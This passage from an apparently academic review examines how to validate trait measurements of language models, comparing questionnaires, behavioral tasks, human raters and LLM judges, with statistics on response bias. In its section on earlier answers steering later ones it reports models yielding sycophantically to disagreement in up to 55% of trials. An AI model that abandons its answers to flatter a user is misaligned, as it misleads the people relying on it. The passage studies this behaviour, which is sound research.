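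A run-level correlation therefore requires using both methods in the same conversation. This determines which scores to pair, but as noted earlier, the correlation could then reflect either a passing disposition or the model keeping its later text consistent with its earlier text.

### Same conversation or separate ones

Kocielnik and colleagues studied this difference with 11 models and four tasks. In a card game, the model decides how many cards to turn over, with more cards meaning more risk. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, sees someone disagree, and answers again. The honesty task asks factual questions and records the model's confidence twice. An implicit association test measures how readily the model pairs social groups with stereotyped words.

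They compared the Big Five questionnaire with one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which behavior follows from intention, and intention depends on a person's attitude, perceived social pressure and sense of control. The second questionnaire names the specific behavior, so a model rates its intention to turn over cards carefully instead of its general caution. In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about .47, while correlations for broad traits rarely exceed .20.

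Each task had two versions of the planned-behavior questionnaire, each asking about one policy, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. Kocielnik and colleagues combined these with 27 settings (every combination of three temperatures, three seeds and three standing instructions) to get 54 rows per model. In a second design, they replaced the settings with 30 short character descriptions, which gave 60 rows. They correlated self-report with behavior within each model, then averaged over models.

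| Questionnaire | Conversation | What varied | Card game | Sycophancy | Honesty | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned behavior | same | settings | .22 | .47 | .67 | −.59 |
| Planned behavior | separate | settings | .12 | −.07 | .53 | −.66 |
| Planned behavior | same | personas | .13 | .41 | .53 | −.64 |
| Planned behavior | separate | personas | .10 | .09 | .38 | −.63 |
| Big Five | same | settings | .06 | .06 | .07 | −.03 |
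| Big Five | separate | settings | .05 | .02 | .07 | −.05 |
| Big Five | same | personas | .21 | .00 | −.08 | .09 |
| Big Five | separate | personas | −.01 | .07 | −.07 | −.04 |

The planned-behavior rows use the intention score, except for honesty, where they use attitude. For the Big Five, the table gives the more predictive of two relevant traits, and a positive value means the correlation was in the expected direction.

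The planned-behavior questions clearly did better than the Big Five in a shared conversation. Using separate conversations removed the correlation for sycophancy, left most of it for honesty, and hardly changed the negative correlation for implicit bias. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations: Claude 4.5 Haiku, which went from .75 to .65, and LLaMA 3.3 70B, which rose from .38 to .66. Qwen 235B fell from .72 to −.14.

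### Earlier answers steer later ones

The models' average behavior explains the sycophancy result. They almost never gave in to the other opinion after a questionnaire about independent judgment, but gave in 43% of the time after one about deferring when uncertain. When the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, they gave in 55% of the time. The questions apparently acted as a weak instruction, although nobody had told the models to behave consistently.

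Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions none of the tasks, changed behavior. With it in the conversation, the models gave in 17% of the time instead of 55%, and they turned over 13.2 cards on average instead of 8.9. So a questionnaire can change the behavior it is supposed to predict even when its scores don't correlate with that behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend measuring behavior in a fresh conversation to learn how a model behaves in ordinary use.

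Reversing the order of the two methods is a useful check when studying the run-level relation itself. A stronger check is to replace the model's own questionnaire answers with answers from a different run before the task begins. If the model's behavior follows the substituted answers, the text in the conversation produces the relation.

### What the 54 rows contain

The rows don't strongly support reading the surviving correlations as a stable disposition that shows in both measures. On sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the scores form two clusters, one for each policy. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations reflect a step between the two versions of the questionnaire, not a gradual relation among the 27 settings.

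For implicit bias, the scoring could produce the negative correlation by itself. The behavioral score measures how well the model's behavior matched the policy in the questionnaire. A model that always shows the same strong bias will therefore score low in the 27 rows about unbiased judgment and high in the 27 rows about quick, intuitive judgment. If it endorses unbiased judgment more strongly than quick, intuitive judgment, as one would expect after safety training, the correlation across the 54 rows will be close to −1.

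The data fit this account. Questionnaire answers differed greatly between the two policies, but measured bias barely differed. When Kocielnik and colleagues instead correlated the change in intention with the change in raw bias, the correlation was .16. They liken the negative correlation to what happens when people try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it, but the scoring seems a simpler explanation.

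A related problem arises in the separate conversations, where the models did the tasks without any policy and the persona data contain one card-game score per persona. Since the correlations use 60 rows per model for 30 personas, each score apparently appears twice, once paired with each policy. A positive correlation then mainly indicates that a model endorses the policy it already follows, which is useful to know but close to a single fact about each model.

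The published confidence intervals treat the rows as independent. For honesty in a shared conversation, the interval is .63 to .72, but correlations for individual models range from −.73 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to .97 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Treating the 11 models' correlations as the sample gives an interval of about .25 to .88. The average is still probably positive, but another set of models could give quite a different value.

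Kocielnik and colleagues say the honesty correlation persists because models with a better attitude to calibration also adjust their confidence more reliably. But the correlation is computed within each model, so differences between models cannot explain it. Their own between-model estimate, from separate conversations, is slightly negative (−.07). The average correlation of .53 comes mostly from three models with correlations of .86 to .97, while seven others are at .15 or below.

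Personas made the self-reports more reproducible but did not improve the prediction of behavior. The correlation between openness scores from two conversations rose from .01 to .61, and the planned-behavior scores also became more stable. But no model that had lacked a clearly positive correlation with behavior gained one. The personas included a former Olympic discus thrower and a designer of television sets, and such descriptions provide little basis for varying deference or overconfidence. With so little relevant variation, the correlation would be low even if the models played their personas consistently.

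The Big Five questionnaire may still distinguish between models, even though it failed within them. Across the 11 models, those with higher average neuroticism took less risk in the card game, with a standardized slope of .63, although the relation within models was close to zero. This was one of eight such comparisons, and another was statistically significant in the opposite direction to the one expected, so the result needs testing on a larger panel of models before anyone relies on it.

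## Deciding when two procedures are different methods

Agreement between two procedures is evidence for a trait only if the procedures could easily have disagreed, whether the data points are models, personas or runs. So a researcher has to judge how different two procedures are before interpreting their correlation. The names of the procedures are a poor guide, because a "questionnaire" and a "behavioral task" may both consist of a model picking a labeled option from a short list.

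### A test for distinct methods

The definition of a method has four parts, and the test compares two procedures on each of them.

- *Source:* the model's claims about itself, its choices and writing, or an observer's opinion of them.
- *Format:* rating statements, choosing among options, or writing freely.
- *Context:* the conversation, standing instruction, language and reasoning setting.
- *Scorer:* a fixed key, a word count, a person or an LLM judge.

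For each part the procedures share, the researcher asks which errors it could introduce. An error creates false agreement only if it affects both scores and differs from one data point to the next. For example, a judge who rates every model half a point too high does not change any correlation, but a preference for high numbers can change many correlations if it is stronger in some models than in others.

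Whether two procedures count as different methods therefore depends on the unit of analysis. A preference for high numbers does little harm when the units are personas of one model, because it is roughly constant across them. A stereotype of how cautious characters talk is a serious source of shared error across personas, but a much smaller one across models in their default state.

The table arranges common pairs from nearly identical to far apart. (A Likert questionnaire asks for ratings of statements on a scale, usually from strong disagreement to strong agreement.)

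| Pair | Source | Format | Context | Scorer | Main errors the two can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sampled answers, and average computed from answer probabilities | same | same | same | nearly the same | all of them |
| Two Likert questionnaires | same | same | usually the same | same | response bias, trained self-description |
| Statements to rate, and scenarios with fixed options | same | different | usually the same | same | trained self-description, some response bias |
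| Questionnaire, and choice task with labeled options | different | partly the same | often separate | same | preference for a label or position |
| Questionnaire, and free text rated by an LLM judge | different | different | often separate | different | habits that the judge and the model acquired from similar training |
| Questionnaire, and free text rated by people | different | different | often separate | different | few, if the conversations are separate |

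Contreras provides a figure for the top row. The probability of each possible answer is available for seven of his 25 models, so he could calculate their average answers directly. These correlated at .999 with the averages from 30 sampled runs. This is a useful check on the number of runs, but it doesn't test whether the questionnaire measures what it should.

How many ways two procedures differ matters less than whether those differences remove the most worrying error they share. Replacing self-ratings with an observer's ratings, for example, does not eliminate response styles. Eid, Geiser and Koch (2025), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple Rater Data*, point out that observers also answer on a rating scale, so many of the same threats to validity apply. If the same observers rate all the models, their rating habits mostly cancel out of the comparison, but if each model rates its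 own output, the habit that affected its questionnaire answers can also affect its behavior score.

### Interchangeable and structurally different methods

Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, argued that interchangeable and structurally different methods require different statistical models. Methods are interchangeable if a researcher could draw them at random from a set of equivalent ones, such as the students who rate a professor's teaching. *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods* explains that such raters have more or less the same access to the behavior of the person they rate.

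Structurally different methods are fixed once the researcher has chosen whom to study, whereas with interchangeable methods the researcher must also sample raters for each person. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, use the example of depression rated by the person, a parent and a sibling. These methods are structurally different because only the person can give a self-report, and replacing the parent's report with the sibling's could lose information.

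Paraphrases of a questionnaire instruction are among the most interchangeable methods in research on language models, since a researcher can write a hundred and draw ten at random. Human raters who all read the same transcripts are similarly interchangeable, as are ordinary user requests written to elicit verbosity. A model's self-description and a human rating of its conduct are structurally different methods, as are a questionnaire and a card game.

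LLM judges are harder to classify. A researcher who picks three well-known models as judges has not sampled them at random, and there may be no large set of equivalent judges to sample from. Languages pose a similar problem. A model may have learned different patterns from its English and Chinese training text, so prompts in the two languages are not random samples from a set of equivalent methods.

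Researchers can use data to check whether two procedures are interchangeable. Geiser and colleagues explain that interchangeable methods should show measurement invariance. For paraphrases, this means that all wordings should give the same average score at a given level of the trait, and their scores should rise with the trait at the same rate. If one wording fails, the researcher should treat it as a different method or drop it.

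Averaging over interchangeable methods reduces the error specific to each one but keeps the error they all share. Suppose the trait contributes .20 of the variance in a questionnaire score, response bias common to all wordings contributes .60, and the particular wording contributes .20. An average over ten wordings has a variance of .20 + .60 + .02 = .82. Two averages over different sets of ten wordings correlate at .80/.82 = .98, although the trait accounts for only 24% of the variance in either. Ten paraphrases therefore amount to one method, measured more reliably, and the researcher needs a different kind of method to fill a second block of a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

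### Prompt perturbations as methods

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose the opposite. The methods in their matrix are changes to the prompt, including paraphrasing, translation, an assigned persona, a longer conversation and step-by-step reasoning. They use an embedding model, which turns text into numbers, to place each response in a space with a few dimensions, such as economic and social position for political opinions. They then divide any observed movement or spread in that space into a trait part, a method part and random error.

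The paper proposes a matrix with three traits (alignment with a target position, coverage of opposing views, and robustness) and four columns (a direct question, paraphrases, other languages and personas), but does not fill it with data. The design is useful for one purpose, testing whether a score stays the same under changes that should not affect it. A researcher who wants to make claims about caution in general should know whether the result holds outside English.

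However, the perturbations are a weak set of methods because they leave the source and the scorer unchanged, so a trained self-description can persist across all of them. A persona instruction also changes the character being measured as well as the way of measuring it. Sakhawat and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the quality of the embedding model, and any error in that model's output can affect the entire matrix.

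The formulas for paraphrase instability and the language score would also distort the correlation between them. Paraphrase instability, *P*, is the average distance of a model's responses from their own center when the wording changes. The language score is *D*/*P*, where *D* is the average distance between a model's positions in different languages. Dividing by *P* makes sense for a single model, because it shows whether translation moves the answers more than rewording does. But if a researcher correlates *P* with *D*/*P* across models to see whether they reflect the same instability, the result will partly reflect the division, because a larger *P* lowers *D*/*P* when *D* stays the same.

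If *P* and *D* are unrelated and their logarithms vary equally, log *P* correlates at −.71 with log(*D*/*P*), because log *P* appears in both with opposite signs. If instability is a perfectly general trait and *D* is always three times *P*, the language score, *D*/*P*, is 3 for every model and cannot correlate with anything. The persona score has a similar problem because it is also divided by a model's baseline variability. Researchers who want to test for a general trait of instability should correlate *P* with *D* directly.

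### Two questionnaires for the same five traits

By the four-part test, the IPIP-NEO and BFI-44 questionnaires are almost the same method. One model answers both about itself, on five-point scales and under similar instructions, and a fixed key scores the answers. Much of the literature on language models nevertheless treats them as two methods. Serapio-García and colleagues found correlations between them across personas, and these correlations are the best-known evidence that a personality test can be valid for a language model.

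The BFI and the IPIP-NEO differ in length and wording. The BFI's items complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who ...", while the IPIP-NEO uses short statements such as "I worry about things". These differences make them alternate forms of one method. They are not strictly parallel forms, which would require the trait to contribute equally to both scores, and random error to do the same. On Campbell and Fiske's continuum between reliability and validity, a correlation between the two belongs near the reliability end. It shows that a model gives a persona much the same profile when the items change, but not that the profile describes how the persona behaves.

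Contreras compared two question formats for measuring 12 candidate tendencies, such as hedging and over-apologizing. For each tendency, his questionnaire had 20 direct statements and five scenarios. Each scenario described a user's request and offered four responses that expressed the tendency to different degrees, and the model chose the one it would be most likely to give. Both formats used the same models, a fresh conversation for every item and the same fixed scoring. Across the 25 models, direct and scenario scores for the same tendency correlated at −.067 on average.

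Simple response bias is an unlikely explanation. About half of the direct statements were reverse-keyed (agreement lowers the score), and the scenario options appeared in a new random order every time, so a preference for high numbers or for the first option should have largely canceled out.

Five scenarios are a small sample of situations, so their scores may be unreliable, but unreliability alone would not explain an average correlation near zero. If the true correlation were .50 and the two scores had reliabilities of .90 and .40, the expected observed correlation would still be .50 × √(.90 × .40) = .30. With 25 models, one correlation has a standard error of about .20, and an average over 12 tendencies is somewhat more precise. Even if the average is near zero, the formats could still agree on a few tendencies.

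Contreras concludes that the formats engage different response processes, and used only the direct statements in his later analyses. The result does not show which format is flawed. Since the direct statements then predicted rated behavior poorly, the scenarios would be worth testing against the same ratings.

Despite this finding, rating scales and scenarios can agree. Zhang and colleagues found strong agreement between similar formats across personas. A persona prompt gives the model a character that it can express in both formats, while in the default state there may be little for both formats to measure. The high correlations between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI also come from personas rather than models, so they cannot be compared directly with −.067.

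### Separating response bias from the trait

Meyer and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on what rating-scale procedures share. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 with public weights and 10 proprietary, and compared them with large samples of people. They used 29 instruments, counting each trait or facet scale separately. Five were the IPIP-NEO scales, and the other 24 came from a risk-taking battery that includes both self-report scales and choice tasks such as lotteries.

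They model each response as follows:

- response = *m* + *d* · (*θ* − *m*) + *b* + random error

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait and *b* is their response bias. The direction *d* is +1 for a forward-keyed item, where agreement means more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. On a five-point scale, a respondent with *θ* = 4 and *b* = 0.5 answers 4.5 on average to the forward items and 2.5 to the reverse ones, because the trait moves the two averages one point from the midpoint in opposite directions and the bias raises both by 0.5.

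With enough items, random error averages out, and the two averages are:

- forward average = *θ* + *b*
- reverse average = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

The constant 2*m* does not affect the covariance across respondents, which is therefore:

- Cov(forward, reverse) = Cov(*θ* + *b*, −*θ* + *b*) = Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)

The forward-reverse correlation has the same sign as this covariance. It is negative if respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and positive if they differ more in bias. (The two cross terms, Cov(*θ*, *b*) and −Cov(*b*, *θ*), cancel. So the sign is informative even if trait and bias are related.)

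Meyer and colleagues assume that trait and bias are unrelated in order to get a percentage. Both averages then have the variance Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*), and the correlation *r* gives the share of bias:

- *r* = (Var(*b*) − Var(*θ*)) / (Var(*b*) + Var(*θ*))
- share of bias = Var(*b*) / (Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*)) = (1 + *r*) / 2

They presented each IPIP-NEO item in a fresh conversation and compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people.

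| Forward-reverse correlation | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | .73 | .64 | .81 | .61 | .68 |
| 51 models whose answers varied | .63 | .57 | .74 | .55 | .59 |
| People | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

People who agree that they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool, whereas models that rate one kind of statement highly tend to rate the other highly too. For neuroticism, the share of bias is (1 + .68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people.

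The middle row leaves out five models that gave the same number to every item. Without them the correlations are lower but still clearly positive. Negation in the reverse-keyed items doesn't explain the pattern either, because restricting the analysis to reverse-keyed items without negation changed the correlations by at most .08.

These percentages are shares of the differences between models, not measures of how large the bias is. Models clustered near the midpoint of the trait estimates, so even a moderate bias could account for most of the small variation between them. The result is just as damaging for a study across models, because correlations depend only on the differences between them.

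### What kind of bias it is

Acquiescence is the tendency to endorse a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this bias in human surveys. Sühr and colleagues had earlier found a sign of it in language models. They rescored all items in the same direction and subtracted the average on reverse-keyed items from the average on forward-keyed ones, which gives 2*b* in the notation above. The difference averaged close to zero for people, but was 0.6 scale points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

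Meyer and colleagues found that some models were biased toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end. They leave the cause open but argue that sycophancy is unlikely, since it should make models agree too much, not too little. Social desirability is also a poor fit, because it would raise agreeableness on forward and reverse items alike and so appear as trait variance.

More capable models showed less bias, but still showed some. Among the open models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, size correlated weakly with bias (−.14 to −.25) and never significantly. Across the instruments that contained reverse-keyed items, absolute bias averaged .48 for open models, .23 for proprietary ones and .09 for the average human respondent. Bias was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality scales.

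### Why reliability depends on the keying

Researchers normally reverse the scores of reverse-keyed items before averaging, and then check whether the items correlate with one another. Response bias makes two items with the same keying correlate positively and two items with opposite keying correlate negatively. For an instrument with *n* items, a share *p* of them reverse-keyed, the average covariance between items follows from the response model:

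- average covariance = Var(*θ*) + Var(*b*) · (*n*(1 − 2*p*)² − 1) / (*n* − 1)

If every item is forward-keyed, the fraction equals 1 and the bias counts in full, as the trait does. If half are reverse-keyed, the fraction is −1/(*n* − 1), slightly below zero, so a balanced instrument that measures only bias should have negative internal consistency.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across the 29 instruments. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −.95 for models and −.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of .61 and a Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of internal consistency, between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the inter-item correlation fell to about zero and alpha turned negative, reaching −.52 on one choice task.

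The relation hardly depended on how the researchers queried the models. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95 across ten conditions that varied the order of the response options, the way of extracting answers, and whether earlier items remained visible. Flipping the response scale for every item doesn't help separate bias from trait, because all items still share the same direction. The researchers suggest flipping it for only half of the items, which might separate the two without rewriting any items, but they have not tested this.

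High reliability can thus be a sign of bias. When Contreras kept only the forward-keyed items of the BFI's extraversion scale, its alpha rose to .93. On Meyer and colleagues' account, alpha would rise like this if the discarded items had been canceling out the bias.

### Limits of the evidence

Meyer and colleagues studied each model in its default state, so their percentages don't apply to personas or to repeated runs. They used a temperature of zero and think it implausible that random sampling would change the results much. That seems right for the sign of the correlations but less certain for the percentages. At temperature zero, a model that is only slightly more likely to choose one number than another can give that number for item after item, whereas averaging sampled answers would show how small the difference is.

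They also tested no base models and covered only personality and risk. Their response model has no term for a preference for extreme or middle answers. Their sample of 56 models is small for studying individual differences. The ten proprietary models in it showed positive but weaker correlations, which they treat as descriptive evidence only.

There is less evidence from choice tasks than from questionnaires. Only two of the tasks included reverse-keyed problems, in which the risky and safe options swap places. In one of these, decisions from description, the swap coincided with a change from gambles about gains to gambles about losses. A model that avoids risk when it can gain and seeks it when it can lose would then keep choosing the same label, which would look like response bias.

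### How two procedures can agree through bias alone

Once the reverse-keyed items have been rescored, an instrument's average score is:

- score = *θ* + (1 − 2*p*) · *b*

If two instruments measure unrelated traits but the same bias affects both, their covariance is (1 − 2*p*₁)(1 − 2*p*₂) · Var(*b*). The table uses a trait variance of .16 and a bias variance of .84, about the shares for neuroticism, and ignores random error. The last column shows the result when both instruments measure the same trait.

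| Reverse-keyed items in the two instruments | Correlation if the traits are unrelated | Correlation if the trait is the same |
|---|---|---|
| none, none | .84 | 1.00 |
| 20%, 20% | .65 | 1.00 |
| none, 50% | .00 | .40 |
| 50%, 50% | .00 | 1.00 |
| none, all | −.84 | −.68 |

Two forward-keyed questionnaires that measure unrelated traits can correlate at .84. If one is forward-keyed and the other reverse-keyed, the correlation is strongly negative even when both measure the same trait perfectly. Both questionnaires should be balanced, because balancing only one removes the false agreement but also hides most of the true agreement, as the other score still consists mainly of bias.

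Bias alone should produce only a small correlation between the full BFI and the IPIP-NEO, because both have many reverse-keyed items. About 36% of the BFI's items are reverse-keyed, as are 40% to 60% of the items on each IPIP-NEO scale. If 36% of the BFI items and 45% of the IPIP-NEO items were reverse-keyed, bias alone would produce a correlation of about .12, although individual BFI scales can be less balanced than the whole questionnaire.

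The other entries of a multitrait-multimethod matrix do not always expose the problem. If all the instruments are forward-keyed, the heterotrait correlations will also be high, which will make the measures look suspicious. But if the caution scales are forward-keyed in both methods and the agreeableness scales are balanced in both, bias produces a convergent correlation of .84 for caution and heterotrait correlations of zero. The caution scales then pass every comparison even though neither measures caution. The researcher therefore has to check the keying of each trait separately.

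A questionnaire and a choice task can also agree because of a model's response habits. On a risk questionnaire, higher numbers might always mean more risk-taking, and in a lottery task, option B might always be the risky one. A model that favors high numbers and the later option will then describe itself as a risk-taker and appear to act like one, while a model with the opposite habits will look cautious on both. Neither score need have anything to do with risk, although the labels "self-report" and "behavior" make their agreement look like strong evidence.

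The false correlation arises only if the two biases are correlated across models. Meyer and colleagues report that a model's bias was more stable within questionnaires, and within tasks, than between questionnaires and tasks, so changing the format gives some protection. If the two biases correlated at .50 instead of 1, the false correlation would fall from .84 to .42, which many studies would still report as moderate convergence. Putting the risky option under A in half of the lotteries, with gains and losses divided equally between the two arrangements, would reduce the false correlation to zero.

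## Using human raters and LLM judges as methods

A rater who reads a model's replies never sees its questionnaire answers, so the model's tendency to choose high numbers or option B cannot carry over into the rating. This makes ratings a good second method alongside self-report. But raters make their own errors, and an LLM judge may share some of them with the model it rates.

### Setting up the ratings

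Contreras used both human raters and LLM judges. The human raters read a full exchange and rated five statements about it, one per trait, on a five-point scale. The three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the same statements, with four worked examples in the prompt. For each trait, the rater saw either a forward-keyed or a reverse-keyed statement, chosen at random.

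The number of ratings limits how strongly human scores can correlate with other measures. In Contreras's study, each model's human score is an average of ratings, with a median of 37 per model, spread over 7 to 19 responses. Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings in half and estimated the reliability of these averages at .31 for deference and verbosity, .47 for responsiveness, .50 for boldness and .62 for guardedness. With a reliability of .31, even a perfect self-report could not be expected to correlate above .56 with the human ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of .80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and 330 for deference. These figures hold only if the extra ratings cover new responses, because more ratings of the same dozen responses would add little information about how the model usually behaves.

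Raters should see the behavior and nothing that hints at the expected score, such as a persona description, the model's name or its questionnaire answers. Quality checks can also leak information from one method to the other. Contreras monitored his human raters with items on which the judges had agreed, but he rightly did not exclude anyone for rating those items differently. Dropping people who disagreed with the judges would have inflated the agreement between the two sets of ratings.

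Because Contreras did not let judges rate their own provider's models, differences in the judges' strictness can distort comparisons between providers. Ten of the 25 models had two judges, whose ratings he averaged, and the other 15 had three, from which he took the median. If Claude rated 0.3 points more strictly than the other two judges, the averages for OpenAI's and Google's models would fall by 0.15 points, while Anthropic's would not change. A researcher can remove such differences by subtracting each judge's average over the models that all the judges rated before combining the ratings.

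Several judges that share a prompt, rubric and set of responses are best treated as one method. Entering each one as a separate method would fill the matrix with high convergent correlations that partly reflect how similar the judges are. The researcher should average their scores but keep the separate scores for later checks.

### What users notice about a chatbot

In the studies so far, people mostly read transcripts. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people instead used a chatbot and then rated it. The unit of analysis is a persona. The study had 500 chatbots, all running on GPT-4o, one for each combination of 100 personality descriptions and five tasks, such as a job interview or travel planning. Each description used five adjectives, such as "extremely kind", to push a single Big Five trait to an extreme.

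Every chatbot answered three personality questionnaires about itself. One participant then completed the task with it and rated its personality on the shortest of the three, which has 15 items. The two methods thus differ in source and context but share a set of items. The three self-report questionnaires correlated at about .85 with one another. Their average rank correlations with the users' ratings were much lower:

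| Trait | Self-report with user ratings | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .58 | .54 to .60 |
| Neuroticism | .33 | .13 to .49 |
| Conscientiousness | .24 | −.03 to .44 |
| Openness | .23 | .14 to .33 |
| Extraversion | .20 | .03 to .40 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that self-report is a poor guide to how a chatbot comes across. Their evidence is substantial, but unreliable user ratings could also have contributed to the result. Each chatbot had only one rater, so the reliability of the ratings can't be estimated. For agreeableness it must have been about .34 or more, because a lower reliability would not allow a correlation of .58. For the other traits it could have been much lower.

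The tasks also limited how clearly some traits could show. Users rated the chatbots designed to be agreeable 1.8 to 2.7 points higher on agreeableness than those designed to be disagreeable, depending on the task. For extraversion, the difference was 1.4 points in the public-service task and 1.2 in travel planning, but only 0.3 to 0.4 in the other three. The correlations between self-report and user ratings were also higher in those two tasks (.40 and .28) than in the others (.19 or less), as expected when a task hardly brings out the difference that the questionnaire is supposed to predict.

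Zou and colleagues also asked users to rate how good the experience had been. In travel planning, this rating correlated at .76 with the user's rating of the chatbot's conscientiousness, but at .04 with the chatbot's self-reported conscientiousness. They take this as evidence that perceived personality predicts the quality of an interaction and self-report does not. But the same person gave both ratings just after the same conversation, so a generally good impression would raise both, much as Thorndike's raters thought that intelligent teachers also had good voices. A fair comparison would need a second person to rate the personality.

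### Observers who are models themselves

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) replaced the user with LLM observers. Their unit of analysis is also a persona. GPT-4o played 100 personas, each prompted with a level from 1 to 6 for each of the five traits. Every persona talked with 15 observers, also played by GPT-4o: five relatives, five friends and five people from the workplace. Each pair acted out five scenarios. The observer then answered a 50-item questionnaire about the persona, and the persona answered the same items about itself.

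| Rank correlation | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report with prompted level | .97 | .95 | .95 | .94 | .93 |
| Observers with prompted level | .55 | .85 | .84 | .84 | .86 |
| Self-report with human ratings | −.25 | .47 | .79 | .63 | .22 |
| Observers with human ratings | .48 | .43 | .76 | .85 | .42 |

The first row is so high because the self-report prompt contained the adjectives that set the trait levels. It contained none of the dialogues, so the self-report could not reflect what the persona had done. The observers had the dialogues but not the adjectives. One persona set to the lowest level of agreeableness rated itself 1.7 on that trait, while the observers rated it 3.0 on average. In the conversation that Huang and Hadfi print, it is timid and reluctant to try anything new, but hardly unpleasant.

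The last two rows suggest that observer ratings match human opinion better than self-reports do, but they rest on only 16 human ratings. With so few ratings, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .48 runs from about −.02 to .79 by Fisher's formula, which is too wide to rank the two methods on individual traits.

Workplace observers rated conscientiousness slightly higher than friends and relatives did, and relatives rated agreeableness higher than workplace observers did. Huang and Hadfi compare this to the way people act differently at work and at home. However, each observer rated only its own conversations, and the scenarios were written to fit the relationship, so the evidence differed as well as the rater. To separate the two effects, a workplace observer would have to rate the family conversations as well.

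The correlations improved with more observers, up to about five to seven, and then leveled off. Huang and Hadfi recommend using that many. But averaging does not remove errors that all the observers share. All 15 observers are the same model as the subject, so the plateau shows only that adding more copies of GPT-4o would not help.

### When judges agree with self-report and people do not

Contreras's result for responsiveness may reflect this kind of shared error. Self-report correlated at .53 with the judges and .18 with people, who agreed with each other at .59. Contreras compared the two correlations using Steiger's test, which is for correlations that share a variable, and obtained *p* = .04. The result would not be significant after correction for the five traits.

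Even a convincing difference would not prove that judges and self-report share something that people lack. Suppose one factor, real responsiveness, underlies all three scores. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the correlations of the self-report, the judges' ratings and the human ratings with that factor, none of them negative, and let nothing else connect the scores. Then:

- *r*(self, judge) = *ab*
- *r*(human, judge) = *bc*
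- *r*(self, human) = *ac*

Self-report will correlate more strongly with judges than with humans whenever *b* is larger than *c*, that is, whenever the judges' averages are the better measure. They could well be better here, because they cover 100 responses per model, while the human averages cover 7 to 19.

Multiplying the first two lines gives a stricter test:

- *r*(self, judge) × *r*(human, judge) = *b*² · *ac* ≤ *ac* = *r*(self, human)

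The inequality holds because *b*² cannot exceed 1. With a single common factor, the correlation between self-report and human ratings therefore cannot be lower than the product of the other two correlations. Noise in the human ratings does not affect the comparison, since it lowers *c*, which appears once on each side. For responsiveness, the bound is .32 (from the unrounded correlations), and the observed correlation is .18, a shortfall of .14. If the shortfall is real, judges and self-report share a second source of variance.

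Twenty-five models are too few to establish this. When Contreras resampled the models, the 95% interval for the difference included zero (−.36 to .07). The correlation between humans and judges could itself lie anywhere from .06 to .86. If the difference stayed at .14, it would take about 60 independent models for the interval to just exclude zero, and about 120 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An earlier version of the paper rejected a single common factor, but that result depended on the scoring mistake that also produced the false correlation for guardedness.

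Surface features of the answers, such as length and formatting, do not produce the judges' agreement with self-report. When Contreras held constant each model's average response length, density of formatting such as headings and bullets, and rate of exclamation marks, the correlation between self-report and judges rose from .53 to .67. The correlation between humans and judges barely changed (.59 to .58), and the one between self-report and humans rose from .18 to .30. The bound for the new correlations is .67 × .58 = .39, so the shortfall shrinks from .14 to .09, which slightly weakens the case for a second common source.

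Length matters much more when the trait is verbosity. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at .87 with word counts, while the human ratings correlated at .44.

No single developer produced the result for responsiveness, since the correlation between self-report and judges' ratings stayed between .47 and .59 whichever developer Contreras left out. He suspects that training has given models a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would influence both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. General capability is another possible explanation that his controls do not cover.

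### Errors that a whole panel shares

Researchers often use several judges, hoping that their errors will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The models labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

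Correlated errors reduce the effective number of judges in a panel, much as family resemblance reduces the effective number of models. The judges' errors correlated at .391 on average, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × .391) = 2.18 independent ones. With the same error correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1/.391, or about 2.6. The judges all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. Their majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%.

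The figure of 2.18 is specific to these judges and this task. The judges labeled sentences, whereas a trait study has them rate traits and usually averages over many responses, which removes errors tied to a single response. The remaining errors are tied to the rated model, such as a judge's liking for its style. A researcher can estimate the effective number of judges by subtracting reliable human averages from each judge's scores and correlating the differences across models. The calculation uses these errors instead of the raw ratings because the ratings should correlate anyway when judges rate the same models.

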